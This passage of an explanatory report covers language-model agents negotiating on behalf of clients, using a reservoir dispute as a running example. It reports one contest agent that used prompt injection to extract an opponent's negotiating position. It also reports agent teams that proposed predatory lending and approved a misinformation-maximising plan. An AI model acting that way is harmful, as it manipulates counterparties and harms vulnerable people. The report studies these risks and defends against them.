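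The water authority can avoid this second negotiation by choosing the interim plan itself, if it has the power. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to this case, in which someone outside the dispute decides which game the parties will play. The authority still wouldn't need to predict how the agents will negotiate, but it would have to make sure that they don't demand more because failing to agree has less serious consequences.

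## Running the procedure with language-model agents

The theory so far assumes that agents understand the procedure and act on their clients' utilities. A language model may misread an offer, give away too much or hold out for more than the other parties will concede. How often it makes these errors depends partly on things the theory doesn't specify, namely the message format, the information agents have about one another, and the model and instructions each client's agent is given.

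### Free conversation or fixed messages

Two agents can negotiate in free text or by exchanging messages with set fields. The A2A and MCP standards allow both. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google announced A2A in April 2025. A2A lets one agent find another, hand it a task and follow the task through stages such as "working" and "completed". More than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, according to Albayaydh and Zhao. But neither standard defines what counts as a valid offer. If an agent promised 70% of the water to one party and 50% to another, A2A would still deliver the message.

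Albayaydh and Zhao put the missing rules inside the A2A messages. For alternating offers they allow three kinds of message: an offer, an acceptance that identifies the offer it accepts, and a refusal that ends the talks. Each offer must give its turn number and the share of every issue, and nobody can move the deadline. A small program, the message checker, reads each message before delivery:

- If the message breaks a firm rule, for example by referring to a deadline that has passed, the checker returns it to the sender with an explanation.
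- If the message is valid but odd, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, the checker delivers it and flags it.
- It delivers everything else, and keeps a record of every message.

The rules sit in a separate file, so the same program can check an auction or any other procedure.

Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. In the basic version, the first agent values good A at 2 points a unit and good B at 1, and the second agent values them the other way around. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces the maximum combined score of 400 points. Splitting both goods in half looks fair but produces only 300, or 75% of that. They ran 30 trials per model in each condition.

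| Model | Messages | Trials with agreement | Share of the maximum, when they agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
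| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The rise to 100% agreement overstates the improvement from fixed messages. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three conversations counted as failures and found that two contained real agreements their software had missed. In one, the agent had written the word for acceptance on the same line as the numbers instead of on its own line. With both agreements counted, the gap between free conversation and fixed messages for the smaller model is one trial in 30. They did not check the other model's two failures.

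The mistake is still a good argument for fixed messages. If software can fail to detect an agreement in an experiment, it can also fail to detect one in a water dispute, and the parties might then get the fallback of 20, 20 and 10 even though they had agreed on plan B. Fixed messages also helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades, although the smaller model barely beat an even split with or without them.

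The checker made results more predictable without clearly improving the average. For the smaller model, it nearly halved the spread. The drop for Llama 4 Scout, from 6.6 to 5.8 points, could easily be chance with so few trials. Albayaydh and Zhao did not measure how much time or money the checking requires. The checker also cannot detect manipulation in a message that follows all the rules.

For the reservoir, the authority could require every offer to name a plan, with volumes and dates, and let agents add a non-binding explanation. The authority's checker could not detect whether an acceptance leaves the city below its fallback, because that check requires the city's utility scores. The city's own scoring program can run it before the city's agent sends the acceptance.

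The auctions in the same study show why a planner should test the behaviour it relies on. One model always bid its true value, but the smaller one hardly ever did, bidding anywhere from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90 to it. If its rivals valued the item at 65 and 40, as in the study's example, none of these bids changed who won or the price of 65. Against a rival who valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have lost. A planner who monitored only the results would have thought both models bid perfectly, and might have discovered the difference after replacing one with the other.

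In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs and agree on exactly the same assignment within six rounds. They succeeded in one of 24 trials, and that assignment achieved only 52% of the possible benefit. Albayaydh and Zhao had kept no transcripts, so they could only guess at the causes, which may include the difficulty of the task for a small model and the strict message format. A planner with three parties could number the proposals and let agents accept one by its number, so that no agent has to repeat a long text word for word.

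Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and each negotiated only with copies of itself. The percentages are therefore probably weak evidence about current models.

### What the agents should know about one another

An agent that knows the other side's utilities can find good trades more easily, but it can also work out how much it could make the other side give up. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested which effect is larger with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The agents had instructions to maximise their own gains and received one of three levels of information: only their own values, a coarse hint such as the other side's ranking of the goods, or everyone's exact values.

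In one setting, three buyers and three sellers each traded a single unit, and all named their prices at the same time. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values the unit at 90 and it costs the seller 30. A bid of 80 and an asking price of 40 lead to a trade at the midpoint, 60. If each knows the other's exact figure, the buyer may bid only 35 and the seller may ask for 85, since each knows the other would still gain at that price. They then don't trade, and lose the 60 they would have gained between them.

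Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible benefit when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and 64.1% when they knew the actual numbers. The prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, and those pairs could have produced over 99% of the benefit. With each of the ten models, sellers asked for more above their costs when they knew the numbers.

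| Setting | Model | Share of maximum with rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Trade in two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade in two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade in two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
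| Trade in ten goods | GPT-5.1 | 63.8% | 80.4% |

Exact values helped some models in the trading game, where two agents exchanged goods over up to eight messages. The harm came from demands like the one in this example. The first agent has three units of X and one of Y, and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. The second has one X and three Y, and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. Swapping three X for three Y gives the first agent a gain of 30 and the second a gain of 270. But if the first agent knows these numbers, it can ask for three Y in return for one X, which would give it a gain of 120 and the second agent a gain of 80. The second agent would still be better off than with no trade, so it may well accept, which would reduce the total gain from 300 to 200.

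GPT-6 Sol made more such demands when it had exact values. In markets that gave the second agent more room for them, the number rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain grew by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's shrank by about 22 points. With ten goods, though, there are so many possible exchanges that the agents needed exact values to find a good one. Having them helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol.

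Exact values can also make agreements more common but worse. When a buyer and a seller bargained over one price, with four messages in total, exact values raised the agreement rate between GPT-5.1 agents from 70% to 93%. Erdogan and colleagues scored the balance of each agreement from 0 to 1, with 1 for an even split. The average score fell from 0.84, equivalent to a 70:30 split, to 0.24, equivalent to about 94:6.

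With two messages, one agent made an offer and the other could accept or reject it. Under full information, a GPT-5.1 seller took 97% of the benefit when it made the offer and 0.4% when it received one, almost exactly as theory predicts for a single offer. With six messages, its shares were 75% and 33%. Longer talks also made the split more even for several other models, but a Grok 4.7 seller that moved first still took nearly all of the benefit.

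Rankings would probably be enough for the reservoir. The conservation body ranks A last, the farmers rank C last and the city ranks D last, so any agent that sees the rankings can tell that B is the only plan nobody ranks last. An authority with a short list of options could therefore share the rankings, keep the utilities private and allow several rounds of offers. Agents can learn some of what they don't know through conversation. In the trading game, going from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's result by 31 points when the agents knew only their own values, and by 3 points when they knew everything.

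The authority should still try both levels of disclosure with the models it intends to use, since Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol responded in opposite ways to the same information. Most runs paired copies of one model. In a smaller test of mixed pairs, exact values lowered the auction results of all six combinations by 5 to 15 points.

### Giving the numbers to a mediator

The planner can also give the exact values to a mediator and withhold them from the negotiators. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models on 30 of their two-good markets. The mediator was a third copy of the model, with instructions to maximise the total gain. It proposed a trade, which took effect only if both agents privately accepted.

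When the mediator had exact values, it came close to the maximum. When it had only rankings or less, the agents did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn from each other's offers while the mediator had to propose a trade from what it already knew. The mediator also differed from the negotiators in its aim and how it communicated, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of who holds the information.

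The mediator in this experiment received true values, but real clients would supply the values themselves and could exaggerate them. The mediator was also instructed to maximise the total. In the reservoir example that instruction leads to plan A, so an authority that prefers the Nash product has to tell the mediator to maximise that instead.

The authority may not need a language model to choose a plan. Once it has four plans and three columns of numbers, a spreadsheet can find the plan with the highest Nash product without error. A language model is more useful earlier, for drafting plans nobody has thought of and turning the clients' objections into changes. The planner can then use a formula to choose among the model's proposals, much as the Habermas Machine uses a voting rule to choose among its drafts.

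### Good agreements are rarer than agreements

Agents that nearly always reach a deal can still reach bad ones. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a test with 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. Buyers and sellers negotiate a price together with other terms, such as the length of a lease, and neither side knows how much the other cares about each term. A higher price only moves money from one side to the other, but the other terms can make both better off. If parking is worth $50 a month to a tenant and costs the landlord $10, a contract without parking wastes $40 a month.

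Five models took part, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran out of time in at most 8.2% of tasks and usually finished within seven of the 20 allowed rounds. But their agreements achieved on average only 57% to 67% of the possible joint benefit.

Liu and colleagues also counted the agreements that were both efficient and reasonably fair. They counted an agreement as efficient if it came within about 5 points of the maximum joint benefit. For fairness, they multiplied the two sides' shares of that maximum and required a product of at least 0.20, which at full efficiency allows splits as uneven as about 72:28. Even with this generous fairness standard, no model met both criteria in more than 8.9% of its agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached efficient deals most often, in 21.2% of cases, but most of those deals were lopsided.

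A planner who reports only the rate of agreement would thus miss most of what went wrong. One remedy is to treat the first agreement as a new fallback. If two agents have split both of Albayaydh and Zhao's goods in half, each has 150 points. A program that knows their utilities can propose that each take all of its preferred good, which would give each 200 points. If either side refuses, the first agreement stands. Howard Raiffa suggested this for human negotiators in 1985 and called the result a post-settlement settlement. The parties risk less by revealing their utilities at this stage because they already have a deal, though they may still exaggerate to get more of the improvement.

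It also helps to make the agent think about the other side. Before each message, the agents in AgenticPay wrote a private estimate of the counterpart's limit and tactics. Without this step, the score of one model, Qwen3-VL, fell by 3.5 points out of 100 in tasks with one buyer and one seller, and by 5.7 points in larger markets. Larger markets were harder in general, with the five models averaging 30.7, compared with 36.4 when there were only two parties.

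A different game shows that even the total benefit can hide a problem. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which groups of three players traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. The players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all. First, 216 people played in these groups. Groups of language models then played with the same chips and values, as did groups made up of copies of a program written for the game. The program estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted or refused, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

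In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the possible benefit and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People mostly proposed to swap equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. In a group of copies, whatever one agent gives away another receives, so the trade doesn't lower the group's total. Against a tougher opponent, the same habit could leave the client much worse off, but the experiment didn't test this because it never mixed the three kinds of player.

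GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newer models in the auctions of Erdogan and colleagues made the opposite error, demanding too much, so the planner cannot assume that an agent will err in either direction. The planner can find out which error a particular agent makes by reading its offers as well as its results, and can test it against a deliberately greedy opponent to see how much that error hurts the agent's results.

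The special program did best in every version, with 74% to 80% of the possible benefit, even though the others often refused its proposals. It worked because it was written for the exact rules of this game. Qian and colleagues suggest combining such a program, which does the calculations, with a language model and a human reviewer.

### Deals made one step at a time

Large negotiations often proceed through a series of smaller deals. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which pairs of parties take turns making commitments. Nobody can withdraw a commitment, and all benefits arrive at the end. Some goals yield benefits in proportion to the commitments made, and others only when every necessary commitment is in place.

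Benac and colleagues compared three simple ways to judge what a partial agreement is worth. The players were conventional algorithms, not language models, but any agent has to make the same difficult judgment. The numbers are the parties' total gain or loss compared with each party deciding alone. The first three columns come from games in which the parties' interests mostly clashed.

| How the parties judge a partial deal | Goals with mixed effects | Mostly harmful goals, with traps | Mostly beneficial goals | Climate role-play |
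|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what it would pay if the talks stopped now | +14 | −13 | +47 | +19 |
| By the harm it risks, as if the benefits will come anyway | −14 | +12 | −261 | −83 |
| By the worst that others could credibly do next | −34 | −197 | +54 | +27 |

No method was best everywhere, and each sometimes left the group worse off than if nobody had negotiated. Some of the averages are very uncertain, especially the −261. The last column is based on five games that a language model derived from position papers by people playing countries in a climate exercise. The top two methods' results in that column are too close to show which is better.

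Suppose the fish need both a minimum summer flow and cool water, and the city commits to the flow before anyone has agreed to release cold water from the bottom of the reservoir. If the second deal fails, the city has given up water and the fish are no better off. The authority can avoid this by making all partial deals provisional until the parties accept the whole package. Provisional deals take some useful pressure off the parties, because one that has already obtained what it wanted can reopen the question later. Where commitments must bind at once, the authority should at least make each one conditional on the others it depends on.

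### When one client has the better agent

Project Deal, the office market in which agents traded employees' belongings, also tested what happens when some clients have weaker agents. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, and nobody could intervene.

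The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants learned only afterwards that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one and that they would carry out its trades.

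The stronger model got better deals:

- A participant completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku.
- For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.
- When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents.
- Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65. Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

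The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Averages near 4 could also result from unfair deals in opposite directions cancelling out, but a second question gave a similar result. Of 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few people, this comparison could have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

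Anthropic studied its own models and its own staff, who had volunteered and had little at stake. Because the models were randomly assigned, the difference between them is still fairly convincing. If that difference carries over to larger disputes, client complaints are a poor way to detect a weak agent, because clients see only the deal their agent made and not the one a better agent would have made.

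If the three parties refuse to use the same model, the water authority could first simulate the negotiation several times, then swap the models between the parties and simulate it several more times. If the chosen plan keeps favoring whichever party has a particular model, the quality of the agents is determining the outcome. The authority could then limit bargaining, for example by using Endriss's procedure, in which each agent submits a single plan.

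### Tough, warm and manipulative agents

Telling an agent to be tough did not make up for a weaker model in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and once Anthropic allowed for this, no significant effect remained. Toughness also did not significantly change the chance of a sale or what buyers paid. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one haggled throughout as a down-and-out cowboy at its client's request. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions did affect their agents' results, so the question is open.

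A much larger experiment suggests why attitude might have mixed effects. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Each agent then negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a tenancy and a job, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Another model rated how much warmth and dominance each set of instructions called for.

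Warm agents earned more points than cold ones in the tenancy and job negotiations because they reached agreement more often. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more in the deals they made, but the two sides together gained less. These are correlations, and people who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways.

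If they hold, the right attitude for an agent depends on what its client gets if talks fail. The city does better under any plan than with no agreement, so it has reason to prefer an agent that reaches deals. A client with a good offer elsewhere loses little when talks fail, so it can risk a tougher agent. The planner usually wants both agreement and a high total, and so has reason to prefer warm agents.

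Preparation seems to be the safer choice. The agent with the best overall result had instructions to work through five subjects before making an offer: its own role and goals, the value of each item, its price limits, the other side's likely priorities and the choice of strategy. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for points won and the top 3% for the impression it left on its counterparts. One winning entry is not enough to establish which of its instructions mattered, but a planner can easily add a step like this to every agent.

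The agent that won the most points for itself used prompt injection. Its messages contained text that the other model treated as instructions rather than as part of the conversation, which led that model to reveal its negotiating position. The victims' ratings put this agent in the bottom 4% for the impression it left, so it did not win the competition overall. In a one-off dispute over water, a stakeholder might accept leaving a bad impression in exchange for a better deal.

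Newer models may resist such tricks better, though the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price while hiding an outrageous clause in the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL both detected the clause and refused. The test was small and used a related trick, and the researchers didn't adapt the attack after a refusal.

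The planner can reduce the danger without relying on the model's judgement. An agent cannot reveal a limit it hasn't been given, so the client's fallback and utilities can stay in a separate program that reports only whether the agent may make or accept a particular offer. A patient opponent could still learn something from the pattern of refusals, which is a reason to limit the number of offers. Fixed messages also help, because if only the numbered fields bind the parties and the checker removes everything else, there is little room for hidden instructions or clauses. The agents then lose the explanations and friendly remarks that seem to help them agree, so the authority might allow free conversation in the early stages and switch to fixed messages once the parties start making binding offers.

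## Checking outcomes against the stated values

Suppose the water authority has announced the Nash product as its rule. To check whether the agents' agreements follow it, the authority needs records of many negotiations. Most of these negotiations will be simulated, because a region renegotiates its reservoir agreement perhaps once every several years.

Each record should contain the outcome, all the offers, and the model and instructions behind each agent. To judge the outcome, the authority also needs utilities, which should come from the clients, not the agents. If the conservation body's agent overrated plan A at 60, as in the summer-flow example, A's Nash product would be 175,000, and an audit using the agent's rating would count every agreement on A as a success.

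### From properties to measurements

Anyone with the records and the clients' utilities can calculate the following:

- Efficiency ratio: as before, the outcome's share of the highest total utility available. No agreement scores 0.28.
- Agreements below a fallback: the share of agreements that leave at least one stakeholder worse off than no agreement would.
- Smallest gain: the gain of whoever profits least from the outcome.
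- Nash ratio: the outcome's Nash product divided by the largest one available. B scores 1, A 0.65, C 0.63 and no agreement 0.
- Match rate: the share of negotiations that end in the plan the announced rule selects.

Albayaydh and Zhao also define envy-freeness, which means that no party would rather have another party's share than its own. In their task with two goods, if each agent receives all 100 units of its preferred good, it values its own share at 200 points and the other's at 100, so neither envies the other. If the first agent also persuades the second to give it 60 units, the second values its remaining share at 80 points and would rather have the first agent's share, which it values at 220.

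This test compares each client's numbers only with that same client's other numbers, so the choice of scale doesn't matter. But a wasteful even split of both goods also passes. The test doesn't apply to the reservoir, where each plan is a single outcome for everybody and no party has a separate share that another could take over.

To measure honesty, Albayaydh and Zhao count the trials in which an agent misstates its valuation and thereby changes the outcome in its own favour. The auction model that hardly ever bid its exact value would have a violation rate of zero by this measure, so a planner should also count the misstatements that did not change the outcome.

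### An audit of 100 negotiations

In an invented example, 100 simulated negotiations end with plan A 55 times, B 30 times, C 10 times and no agreement 5 times. The last column shows what the authority would have measured if the agents had followed the Nash product every time.

| Measurement | Audit | B every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency ratio | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| Agreements below a fallback | 0 of 95 | 0 of 100 |
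| Average smallest gain | 17.5 | 30 |
| Average Nash ratio | 72% | 100% |
| Match rate | 30% | 100% |
| City's average utility | 75 | 65 |
| Farmers' average utility | 62.5 | 60 |
| River's average utility | 28.3 | 40 |

The agents broke the rule in 70 of 100 runs, although an authority that looked only at the first two rows would be pleased with the results. Their efficiency ratio was still slightly higher than that of agents that never broke the rule. The ratio is highest for plan A, which has the highest total, so it measures compliance with a different rule, maximizing the total, which the authority never announced.

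The second row could not have revealed a problem, because no plan on the list leaves anybody below the fallback. To find out whether the agents protect their clients, the authority could add a plan worth (95, 80, 5) and see whether the conservation body's agent refuses it.

The match rate and the average utilities both show the failure. On average, the city gets 10 points more than the rule would give it and the farmers get 2.5 more, while the river gets 11.7 fewer. Of the 100 outcomes, 55 match the plain sum, which selects A, and only 30 match the announced rule. With 100 runs, chance could move the match rate by about 9 points either way, far too little to explain the difference from 100%.

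A low match rate is not always this serious. If two plans had almost the same Nash product, agents could pick the second-best half the time and do little harm. The authority should therefore also report the Nash ratio and how it calculated it. Here the ratio averages 72% over the runs. Averaging each party's gains before multiplying them gives 79%, because the river's good runs make up for its bad ones.

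### Finding the cause

The audit does not show why the agents favour plan A. The city's agent may move first or run on a better model, or the conservation body's agent may misunderstand its client. The authority can test these explanations by changing one factor at a time and rerunning the negotiations.

| Test | What the authority changes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the roles | Who makes the first offer, and the order in which the instructions name the parties | If the results change, position matters as well as the clients' interests |
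| Swap the models | Which model acts for which client | If the results follow a model, the better negotiator is winning |
| Reword the instructions | Wording, tone and length limits, but not the meaning | If the results change, they depend on phrasing |
| Use held-out rankings | Nothing, but each client ranks new plans and its agent does the same | If the rankings differ, the agent has the wrong objective |
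| Vary the welfare function | The rule the agents or mediator must follow | If the results stay the same, the rule has no effect |

The first two tests address known weaknesses. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) lists a bias towards agents that speak first and the dominance of more articulate agents among the ways collective decisions by language models go wrong. If the share of plan A falls from 55% to 20% when the conservation body's agent opens the talks, the order of offers explains most of the failure. Small changes are harder to interpret. With 100 runs in each arrangement, a rise in the match rate from 30% to 40% could easily be chance, but a rise of more than about 13 points probably isn't.

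The fourth test resembles the ranking of ten books in Project Swap. It should use plans that were not used to write the agent's objective, because an agent can reproduce its client's earlier answers and still misjudge a new offer. If all three agents rank the new plans as their clients do, the fault is probably in the bargaining.

The last test works only on cases where the rules disagree. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), which studies agents that debate how to allocate resources, calls a problem non-degenerate if no allocation is best under every welfare function it considers. The reservoir table distinguishes the sum, the Nash product and leximin on utilities from one another, but not the Nash product from the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Adding plan F from the earlier comparison would separate those two.

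Welfare rules can differ on who gets any chance at a scarce resource. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) derives the best lottery for scarce places under different welfare functions. Suppose three people would gain 4, 2 and 1 points from a single place. The utilitarian rule gives it to the first person for certain. The egalitarian rule gives them chances of 14%, 29% and 57%, so that each expects the same benefit. A test case like this would show which of the two rules a system follows.

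After release, the authority can't experiment on real negotiations without the parties' consent. It can still rerun each case in simulation with the actual plans and utilities, and repeat the tests whenever someone changes a model or an instruction.

### What satisfaction surveys miss

All three parties in the audit might say they are satisfied with the results. The city and the farmers get more than the rule would give them. The conservation body averages 28.3 points, well above its fallback of 10, and it cannot know that it should have received 40 unless somebody tells it about the Nash product. Participants in Project Deal likewise rated the weaker model's deals as no less fair than the stronger model's.

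Surveys also leave out stakeholders who cannot answer, such as the fish and the people who will farm there in 30 years. Averages can hide the one party that lost. For example, satisfaction scores of 9, 8 and 4 out of 10 average 7.

A survey is still worth running because it can reveal faults in the utility functions. If the conservation body dislikes an outcome that scores highly under its own function, the function probably leaves something out. The authority can also ask whether the clients understood what their agents signed.

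### The Social Welfare Function benchmark

A planner who lets a language model weigh competing interests needs to know how the model does so without a rule. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having each one assign jobs to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Each job was a mathematics problem or a question that required several facts. The benchmark has 63 cases with 50 jobs each, and it counts receiving a job as a benefit, as it would be for a person looking for work.

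Giving the jobs to the ablest recipients produces more correct answers for the money, but leaves the others without work. Shi and colleagues measured efficiency as correct answers divided by cost. For fairness they used 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*² × the average of *x*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of jobs recipient *i* has received and *n* is the number of recipients. If three of the 12 recipients split all the jobs equally, fairness is 0.25. If six do, it is 0.5. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency.

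| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Always one of the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Always the recipient with the fewest jobs | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, meaning they favour total output over equality. All 20 models distributed the jobs less equally than random choice would have. But none exceeded an efficiency of 70, while a competent utilitarian would have come much closer to 122. Part of the inequality seems to come from poor judgement. Several highly rated models relied more on the ability ratings they received at the start than on the results they saw afterwards, so they kept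 giving jobs to recipients that performed only moderately well.

The researchers then tried to make ten of the models fairer by changing their instructions. Promising a reward for equal distribution or threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, roughly as much as bringing one more recipient into the work. Appeals to evidence and to fairness as a value raised it by only 0.03 and 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose most, by 0.23 under threat, but its efficiency fell by about a quarter. Even under threat, fairness stayed below 0.6 for six of the ten models.

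A length limit had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek-V3 had to justify each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Shortening an agent's answers to save money might therefore change whose interests it favours, so the rewording test should include length limits.

These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones, and newer work suggests that the lean depends on the task. Forster and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in an educational setting, in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while a numerical aggregation rule tended to maximise total utility. The comparison covered only one aggregation rule. A planner should therefore measure the lean of its own model on its own kind of dispute.

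### Teams of agents that behave worse than their members

The audit treats each party's agent as a single model, but the city might use a team, with one agent collecting data, another costing the plans and a third writing offers. Testing each agent separately may not be enough. In an Anthropic study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model.

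Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a consultant's proposal to a client. The researchers based these on conduct that US agencies had punished, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were programming tasks in which the business goal conflicted with an ethical one. One was to recommend news when false stories attract more readers, and the other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. Language models graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the programming tasks, the researchers measured results directly, for instance by counting missed sepsis cases.

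In the lending task, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes instead. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, offering them repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to defend these practices to regulators.

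The next table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Refusals could inflate the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams, because a refusal earns a perfect score and single agents refused more often. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap for Opus 4.1 shrank by about 22%. They also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing who had written them. These raters gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38. The grading model gave them 0.85 and 0.42, so it somewhat overstated a difference that the human raters also found.

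The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the work into narrow jobs and left the ethical constraints out of the descriptions, so the agents doing the jobs ignored those constraints. Agents who raised objections by email got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In one programming run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm. Shen and colleagues report that simply adding reviewers did not close the gap.

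The newer Opus 4.5 nearly eliminated the gap in two of the three settings but left it unchanged in the third. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. The researchers chose tasks that would bring out a conflict, and their teams worked towards one goal instead of negotiating against each other, so the effect probably won't be the same size for the reservoir.

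The first cause could easily occur there, though. If the city's managing agent doesn't pass on a ban on disclosing confidential data, the agent that writes the offers won't follow it. The authority should test each team as a whole and check that every hard limit reaches the agent that sends the offers.

### The "Fair Agents" framework

Forster and colleagues propose a framework that covers objectives, combining rules and evaluation together. They designed it for recommendation systems, with tourism as their main example. Travellers want suggestions that suit them, hotels want visibility, and residents want fewer crowds. The system would work as follows:

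1. The designers find out what each group values, through surveys, interviews or joint design sessions, and turn this into measurable objectives.
2. Each group gets at least one agent, which draws up a ranked list of suggestions. The agents cannot see one another's instructions or preferences.
3. A voting rule combines the lists. The designers compare several rules and measure how much influence each group has on the final ranking.
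4. The system explains to the user how far the result meets each group's objectives.
5. The designers evaluate the agents separately and together, and ask real users and focus groups for their opinions.

One of its measurements is fairness regret, the difference between the best possible result for an agent's objective and the result the agent got. If each party's favourite plan counts as its ideal, the average regrets in the reservoir audit are 15 points for the city, 22.5 for the farmers and 19.7 for the river. Choosing B every time would produce regrets of 25, 25 and 8. The total is slightly lower in the audit (57.2 against 58), which makes it look as if the agents did well to ignore the rule.

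The result changes if the authority divides each party's regret by that party's largest possible gain. In the audit, the river misses out on 52% of its largest gain, while under B no party misses out on more than 38%. Regret has the same weakness as the welfare functions that compare points across columns, so a planner who uses it should state the scale.

The framework is useful as a list of things to decide and measure, and it requires evidence about the whole system as well as its parts. But it is a proposal that Forster and colleagues have not tested. They plan to study whether stakeholders' values can be built into the agents effectively, and to compare voting rules with mediation by language models and the whole system with one that uses no language models. The last comparison matters most for a planner with a small budget, since running several agents for every request is slow and expensive.

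### Who sets the tests, and what to publish

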